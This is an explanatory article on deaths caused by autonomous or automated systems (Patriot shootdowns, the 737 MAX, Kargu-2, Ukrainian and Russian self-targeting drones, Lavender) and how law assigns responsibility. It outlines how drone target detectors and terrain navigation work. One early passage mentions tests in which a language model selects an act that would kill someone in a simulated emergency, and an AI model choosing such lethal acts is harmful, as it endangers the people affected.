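# Lethal decisions by autonomous AI systems and how the law responds

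## What counts as a machine making a lethal decision

An autonomous lethal decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out by itself, resulting in a person's death. Most of the public argument concerns weapons. Governments have debated for more than a decade what to do about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. But software also steers cars, adjusts the pitch of airliners and sets doses of drugs, and AI agents (models that do computer tasks with little supervision) may come to do work in which a mistake could kill someone. Different laws apply to these machines. International humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, requires armed forces to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack, whatever weapon they use. Makers of cars and medical devices must meet regulators' safety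 rules, and can be held liable in court when a defective product hurts someone.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that an AI "decided to kill" may be making any of three claims. The literal claim is that a system killed someone through an autonomous decision. In the strict sense, an autonomous decision is a choice among possible actions that a system makes and carries out without a human choosing or approving that particular action. People may have built the system, bought it and switched it on that morning, but they did not choose the target or the moment.

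People also say a machine made a lethal decision when a human approved the killing with little scrutiny. In these cases the machine provides decision support, meaning that it recommends an action and a person must agree before anything happens. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in 20 seconds on average. A human formally decided each of those strikes, but how much judgment the human exercised depends largely on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

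Some cases are tests in which nobody dies. A researcher describes an emergency to a language model, or gives it control of a simulated one, and the model selects an act that would have killed someone had the situation been real. Such a test can show that a model will select a lethal act under those instructions, but not that any system in use has killed. How well it predicts what a model would do in real use depends on how closely the test resembles something the model would really control.

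The differences matter for law because a remedy for one problem can leave another untouched. A rule that a human must approve every strike would forbid a weapon that fires on its own, but not the 20-second approval, which already complies. Mako favours such a rule, but concedes in the Lieber Institute article that rushed oversight is unlikely to prevent violations once the speed and volume of AI decisions overwhelm the operators. Some definitions deliberately cover both problems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, quotes a 2015 Human Rights Watch definition of "fully autonomous weapons" that includes systems with so little human supervision that people are "effectively" uninvolved. Including these systems is reasonable, but it makes cases harder to count because a weapon with an inattentive supervisor falls into the same category as a weapon with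 none.

### Where the human stands

Engineers describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A human out of the loop has no role after someone starts the system.

The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, can be switched between two modes that give its operators different roles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The radar and missiles are the same in both modes, but if the operator does nothing, the Patriot will fire only in automatic mode.

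The position of the human often depends on how people use a machine rather than on how they built it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on human control of AI in the US Department of Defense, cites Brian Cox's description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. The human's position also depends on which part of the process the loop covers. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. There is a human in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the last stretch of guidance.

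The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, from a "firing loop", in which the weapon fires. A person can write every rule that leads a weapon to fire without taking part in the firing. Much of the confusion about who made a lethal decision comes from considering only one of these loops.

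Being on the loop is the hardest position to assess, because it depends on whether the human has time to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had human-supervised autonomous modes. These systems protect bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast for a human to respond. Such attacks probably also leave little time for a considered veto.

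### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Some machines follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as taking a set action when a sensor gives a certain reading. Anyone with the code and the input can work out what the machine will do. Other machines learn their behaviour from examples. Their developers choose the training data and goal, but they don't write the individual responses and may be unable to explain them afterwards.

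Mako points out that the programmers of a system that uses deep learning could argue that they had no way to anticipate a particular failure in combat, since they don't fully understand the system's inner workings. A harm for which no person seems fairly answerable, because no one chose or could foresee what the machine did, is called a responsibility gap. Learned behaviour makes it easier to argue that there is such a gap, but lawyers disagree about whether it is real.

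Some writers reserve the word "autonomous" for more sophisticated machines. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares two kinds of drone. One that locks onto a target and tracks it through a camera would resemble a heat-seeking missile and would not be truly autonomous, even if no human controlled or supervised it. One that can distinguish many kinds of target by subtle cues would fit most definitions of lethal autonomous weapons systems. There is a wide grey zone between the two, and an observer on the ground can't tell which kind is overhead. This is a serious difficulty for arms control. Sophistication matters less than one might expect to the narrower question of whether a human chose a particular death, because machines following crude rules took that choice away from people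 long before anyone trained a neural network to find targets.

### Five questions, and the landmine

Any death that people attribute to a machine raises five questions: what the machine decided, what people had decided in advance, whether anyone could have stopped the machine in time, how strong the evidence is, and who was held responsible.

The landmine is the simplest case, since it can only explode or not explode. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, defines such a mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". People choose the trigger and the place, but after that nobody chooses the victim, and nobody is watching who could stop the explosion. It is fair to object that a pressure plate doesn't choose anything, but that objection is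 about the word "decision" and doesn't change what happens to the person who steps on the mine.

The evidence of harm is good. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, a five-year high, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). At least 1,955 of the victims died, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported. (These totals include shells and bombs that failed to go off when someone fired or dropped them, so they overstate the toll of mines alone.)

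The treaty gives states duties that don't depend on finding who is to blame for each death. States that join promise never to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. They must also clear the mined areas under their control within ten years, unless the other parties grant more time. This duty applies no matter who laid the mines, so nobody has to prove what a soldier intended decades ago. The treaty's weakness is that states can stay out or leave. It binds 162 countries, but ABC News reported that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had pulled out, and that Russia, which never joined, was using mines widely in Ukraine.

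### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The human role differed between the two incidents, though people often cite them together as an early case of a machine killing by mistake.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that programmers had based the computer's criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's identification transponder had a fault unknown to its crew and didn't reply when the battery queried it. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether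 to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Humans approved this engagement under pressure, relying on the machine's output. The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously" because it lacked its own communications equipment and had only a relayed link to its headquarters. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation, and the speed of action that came with it, was likely sufficient on its own to cause the shootdown. That seems too strong, because the British board of inquiry found that a working transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, and Brookings itself acknowledges that other systems might have averted the tragedy.

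The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 in April, comes closer to a launch that nobody chose. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before any firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and the missile switched on its seeker in flight and found the F/A-18.

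The official account put more weight on human error. In The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command attributes the death to operators at two batteries and a command centre who all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The two versions can both be true, since people may have thought the missile was real without meaning to launch at it yet. The public can't check much further because the Army's inquiry reports and the full study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, are classified.

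The public evidence points to choices that people made well before the war. The Defense Science Board's summary (2005) describes a largely automatic way of operating, suited to heavy missile attacks, and operators who had learned to trust the software. But in 30 days of war, those operators faced only nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) finds automation bias in the operators but traces it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise treats the Patriot as a case of bias that comes from organisational policy. In a later paper, Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever role the manual gives the human.

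Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that no one had faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. The more consequential response came from the Air Force, which took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

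### The 737 MAX

Software that no one meant to be harmful forced two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into fatal dives that no one chose. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that its angle to the oncoming air was too steep. The two planes, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false data from a single sensor led MCAS to force the plane into repeated dives that the pilots eventually could not overcome, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

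However, people had set the conditions for them. The US regulator, the FAA (2022), listed the safety issues in the design, starting with the reliance on one sensor and the way the software reset itself and issued its command again. Indonesian investigators also found that someone had wrongly calibrated a replacement sensor on the Lion Air plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

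Boeing's design relied on pilots to intervene if MCAS malfunctioned, which proved a weak safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. They also didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about it. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before the crash and landed, but a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019) suggests that the third pilot's help was crucial.

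The evidence on the 737 MAX is far better than for the Patriot. It includes the accident investigators' findings and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which staff gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records over 18 months. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but its main conclusion, that Boeing failed in its design and the FAA in its oversight, fits what the Indonesian investigators found about the sensor and the pilots.

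Even so, the criminal case ended without a trial of the company. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They then made a non-prosecution agreement with the company, dated 29 May 2025 in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*, and a court dismissed the charge that November. The agreement required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion in fines and take remedial steps. The federal appeals court left the dismissal and the agreement in place (Fifth Circuit, 2026). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined in May to rehear the families' appeals. The trial judge had approved the dismissal only because he believed he had no power to refuse it, and he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). It would be hard to call this a responsibility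 gap, because investigators knew which company had designed the software and which agency had certified it, but the families still could not force a trial.

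## Drones that chose their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

The deaths in the Patriot and 737 MAX cases were accidents, but in Libya and Ukraine, armed forces have reportedly launched drones to find and attack targets without anyone approving the targets. The three best-known reports rest on very different evidence: a few lines in a UN document, a drone manufacturer's claims, and computers that Ukrainian investigators took from wreckage.

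### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord drove the forces of rival commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. Turkey had sent the government advisers and weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area before it dives at a target and explodes.

The claim that the Kargu-2 drone acted on its own comes from paragraph 63 of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that these systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

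The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although people often cite this paragraph as the first record of a machine killing someone without a human choosing the target. It wrote that larger, piloted drones "or" the Kargu-2 attacked the convoys, so a reader can't tell which aircraft attacked which convoy. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapon could do. An operator may have kept the link open and picked every target, which would fit the words "remotely engaged" better. The next paragraph doesn't settle the matter either, because the panel credits both kinds of aircraft together with harassing Haftar's troops and defeating their air defences.

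People outside the panel cannot easily check its account, which draws on confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, published analysis and social media. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it only had to establish that Turkey had sent the weapon, which it did. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM has obvious reasons to deny this, but nothing in paragraph 63 refutes his denial. There is good evidence that the drone was in Libya. It may have attacked autonomously there, but there is no proof that such an attack killed anyone.

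### A test near Chasiv Yar

Six years later, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said outright that autonomous drones had killed people. He was speaking at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, and New Scientist reported his account in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He described a single test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine.

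SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) retells how operators launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes to an area that people had chosen. There the drones switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to their operators and sent back no video, so nobody saw the attacks. Crews later flew piloted drones over the same ground and found the results, which Kokhanovskyy put at "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

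The evidence that the ten drones killed these soldiers is therefore that their bodies were in the right place afterwards. This gives the claim some support, but artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers along the same front every day. Footage of the area from just before the launch would make the case much stronger.

The rest depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. Mako notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the subject because he sells drones, wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery that needs humans only at the last step, according to *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But he told the story at his own government's event, and he admitted that nobody had adopted the method, which someone inventing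 a success would probably have left out.

SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking at Chasiv Yar. There is also some doubt about what the mode does. In *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link. If so, Russian jamming, rather than a crew's choice before launch, could determine when Ukrainian control ended.

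If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, this was an autonomous decision in the strict sense, because people chose the area and time but the software chose the victims, and nobody could call the drones back. His statement that "everything it sees will be killed" is hard to reconcile with IHL, because a drone may also see a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports one academic's inference that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That would explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test, as would legal concerns.

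### How a drone recognises a target

With most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target. The pilot flies the drone by video, marks a target on the screen, and lets software steer the final approach. Soldiers and engineers call this "last-mile" guidance. It became popular because pilots were losing their connection just before impact, when the enemy jammed the signal or the drone dropped below the radio horizon.

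The software behind last-mile guidance is fairly simple in principle. As the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains, the drone stores an image of the target and locks onto it, even if the target moves. It looks for the same pattern in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in the centre. It doesn't need to classify the object as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already done that. Pilots can be hasty, as can people who approve targets from a computer's list, but with last-mile guidance a person has at least picked out the object.

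Russia was already using machine-vision tracking on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said intercepted footage showed a Molniya locking onto targets automatically, as Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*.

To choose a target without a pilot, a drone needs a different kind of software, a detector that can find a type of object without anyone pointing it out. Developers label the objects in thousands of pictures and train a neural network until its answers match the labels. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the categories can be anything from "river" to "military truck" to "person". In flight, a typical detector examines each camera frame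 and lists the objects it has probably found, with a position and a confidence score for each. A rule then picks one, for example the object with the highest score above some minimum, and the drone steers towards it much as it would after a pilot's lock-on.

A low minimum score will make the drone attack things that merely resemble the target, while a high one will make it fly past real targets. Smoke, poor light or an unusual angle makes both errors more likely. An analyst who had talked to many branches of Ukraine's military told GZERO Media that those branches did not let drones combine detection and flight into a fully autonomous attack, because there were still far too many false positives.

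Navigation is a separate task from finding a target, although it can use the same camera and computer. When jamming blocks satellite signals, a drone can navigate by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground along its route. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* describes an earlier Russian model with a 14-megapixel camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small computer made by the US chip company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board. A Jetson found in a drone's wreckage could therefore have been used for navigation, targeting, or both.

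### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The Insider reported that the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that no human had piloted the drone.

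According to them, operators programmed the drone before launch to fly to that petrol station, and loaded pictures of the terrain into its computer. The computer compared these pictures with the landmarks below to stay on course. Close to the station, a detector took over and chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached them because it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

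Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Her description is narrower than many headlines and doesn't cover the killing of soldiers or attacks by Ukrainian drones, so it is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's story.

### The evidence from the wreckage

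The three deaths are not in doubt, but the machine's role in them is harder to establish. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) details the Ukrainian case. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones and could read the terrain images and code stored on them because the data was not encrypted.

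The missing antennas and the radio silence rule out a pilot steering the drone by radio. A pilot could still have steered it through a long fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, though this would probably have left cable or a spool in the debris. Even without a pilot, the drone may not have chosen its own target. DroneXL points out that a drone can fly to preset coordinates using autopilot methods that are decades old.

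A drone flying to preset coordinates could use a Jetson, although DroneXL argues that it would have no use for one. The same article describes another Russian drone, the V2U, using a Jetson to match camera images with stored terrain when satellite navigation fails. A Molniya could do the same and then dive at a spot that someone had marked on a map, so the hardware alone doesn't show whether the drone chose its own target.

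Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the drone's code showed which types of target it had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, this is by far the best evidence that the drone selected its own target, since a drone that only needed to navigate would have little reason to recognise a propane tank as something to attack. But this is the officials' own interpretation, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Outside confirmation is limited to the hardware. Times reporters saw debris from two drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins.

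It is also unclear whether the readable computer came from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider writes that experts had found the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. If the code came from another Molniya, investigators are inferring that the fatal drone ran the same software as others of its type flown against the same city in the same weeks. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong. Even code from the fatal drone would show only what the drone could recognise, not which object it had selected when it hit the wall. The officials' use of "most likely" about the tanks suggests that they don't have a record of the selection.

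Other reports from around the same time support the Ukrainian account. DroneXL notes that on 3 July, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov described a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cautiously treated that case as a sign that navigation and targeting might now run without humans. Russia had also been testing self-targeting on the V2U for months, although a person still picked the objective on some of those flights. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes V2Us that lacked the parts needed for operator control and appeared to select targets independently. Its description of the hardware comes from Ukrainian technical analysis, so it is not a fully independent second source.

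Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia carried a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. Its builders apparently wanted to keep its contents secret, yet they left the computer unencrypted, perhaps because they were rushing to test it.

Weaker claims of this kind have spread before, so caution is justified. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* examined an earlier claim that Russia had used an AI-guided drone, the KUB-BLA, and found that the story rested mainly on two press releases, one of which never mentioned the weapon. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* reports a pro-war Russian channel's claim that Ukrainian drones home in on facial outlines, while a Ukrainian channel that looked at the footage suggested that it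 showed an ordinary drone with a directional explosive charge. The evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case is much stronger, because it includes physical wreckage and a computer whose data people could read.

Some specialists also doubt how capable such drones are. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described full autonomy as "well out of reach" for Ukraine's own drones and said it would probably remain so. But the article was about drones working entirely without pilots, a much harder problem than finding a large tank at a known location. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, accepted the account of the strike but called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The drone probably did select its own final target, but to confirm this, outside experts would need to examine the code and know which wreck it came from.

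### What people chose and what the drone chose

People made most of the decisions that led to the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. They picked the petrol station, decided that the drone should attack propane tanks, and launched it into a city. The software chose only which object at the station to hit. It did not choose to kill anyone, and Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because the drone couldn't fly around a building.

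A pilot using last-mile guidance would have selected the tank and watched the video as the drone approached. The pilot might have noticed the wall, or the people beside it, and turned the drone away, or might have hit the wall too. According to DroneXL, Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, told CNN that Russian drones had struck petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. This strike apparently caused three of those deaths. Nobody has published how many of the 54 drones had pilots, so the figures can't show whether autonomy made the attacks more dangerous.

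Some experts take the opposite view from the campaigners, and told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI in future. They argue that an artillery shell cannot detect what it will hit, whereas a drone with a camera can examine a target and decide whether to strike. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what the developers have trained the drone to detect. A drone trained to detect propane tanks will strike one even if people are standing next to it, unless developers have also trained it to recognise people and programmed it to break off when it does.

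The division of labour also makes this a poor example of a responsibility gap. If the petrol station had no military use, attacking it was unlawful whoever or whatever picked the tank, regardless of what a future UN treaty might require. The obvious people to hold responsible are those who chose the station and ordered the launch. Chasiv Yar is a harder case because the software there reportedly chose the victims. Mako, in Small Wars Journal, writes that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that it becomes less clear how to divide the blame among the commander, the engineers, the manufacturer and the state.

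Mako also warns that autonomous weapons may leave little evidence, since there is no operator's log or video feed to examine. That was the problem at Chasiv Yar, but in Zaporizhzhia the lack of a pilot may have helped the investigators. A drone without a link to an operator has to carry its instructions on board, so anyone who recovers an intact and unencrypted computer can learn what its makers wanted it to attack. Russia could remove this source of evidence by encrypting the computers in its next batch of drones.

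Pursuing Nvidia is unlikely to be useful. The company told Kramer that the Jetson Orin was a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, and that it did not sell the computer in Russia, though resellers sold it widely elsewhere. The module costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another one in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports.

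### Current use and Ukraine's policy

Ukrainian officials say Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026. Local air defence officers told the Times that the drones had mostly attacked petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they did not know why Russia had picked those targets. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thought the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could fix them. In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Molniyas were using AI to search for and hit targets autonomously. The Russian outlet was repeating a statement by Beskrestnov, so the report was not a Russian admission.

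The autonomous Molniya is hard to stop because it has no control link to jam, so its own operators can't call it off either. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian crews have shot Molniyas down with interceptor drones. Dummy targets, which the expert Maksym Savanevskyi discussed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), might also fool the drone's detection software. A decoy works if it looks enough like a real target to the software, and a harmless object that happens to look like a target can draw an attack for the same reason.

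Ukraine is moving in the same direction, though its official position is more restrictive. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found considerable progress on partial autonomy, with humans still overseeing decisions to attack. But much of the search for targets is now automated. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), quotes praise for AI that spots a target from a kilometre away when the person may not see it at all. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted that nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

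These tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's stated policy, though reports differ on its exact terms. SOFX describes a rule that a human must verify the target before any strike. Mako describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception, which, taken literally, would outlaw the last-mile guidance that Ukrainian pilots use every day. dev.ua, citing sources in the defence industry, reports a narrower ban that covers only the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. The analyst who spoke to GZERO Media said the military shares the view that humans must be able to intervene, but has no formal strategy behind it.

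The rule may soon loosen. Officials at the London event indicated that the government was discussing more flexibility with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware. If dev.ua's version is right, Ukraine may not need to change much, because a ban that protects only personnel would already allow a drone to pick out fuel tanks by itself. The Molniya was apparently doing this in Zaporizhzhia when it killed three people.

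## AI systems that recommend targets for humans to approve

Much of the AI in today's wars is decision support, which analyses intelligence in an office and recommends whom or what to attack. The most disputed example is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence has used in Gaza to help find members of Hamas's military wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human separately decides whether to strike. The dispute is over how much thought people gave to those decisions.

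### How Lavender reportedly scored people

Abraham (2024) revealed the Lavender program in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Most later claims about the program are based on their accounts.

According to these officers, developers gave Lavender data about known militants, and it learned which characteristics those militants shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known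 militant and changing phones every few months.

The technique can give high scores to innocent people who resemble militants. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), by the international law researcher Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak, helps to explain this weakness by describing the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a few confirmed militants and a large population about whom they know nothing for certain, so the software can only measure how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. One source who had worked with the developers said the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the software to treat their habits as suspicious.

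People chose the score above which someone became a potential target, and they kept changing it. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. According to B., Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the total rose and fell with the threshold. That figure is the list's maximum size and doesn't measure how many people the army bombed.

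### What the officers checked

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. Abraham reported that the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked a name.

The only remaining identity check for suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. described checking this by listening to a voice, spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of a personal routine, though other writers have presented it as an average for the whole army.

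Officers then put the names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a target came home. Two sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks, although B. recalled the limit dropping to five for a time. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on these targets, to save expensive bombs. People made all of these choices, which would have killed many civilians even if every name Lavender picked had been correct.

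### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In its April 2024 statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

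The fullest account is on a web page that the Israel Defense Forces last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It describes a chain of human decisions. An intelligence analyst identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists and weighing legal and humanitarian considerations. Before each strike, the military must take feasible precautions and compare the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians. It must make this comparison for each strike individually, never by category.

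A person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack under these rules. The same applies to Habsora, or "the Gospel", a separate tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. The IDF says both tools draw on intelligence that people have already gathered and assessed, and that the tools make mistakes less likely. In a Washington Post investigation republished by NZ Herald, the IDF said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

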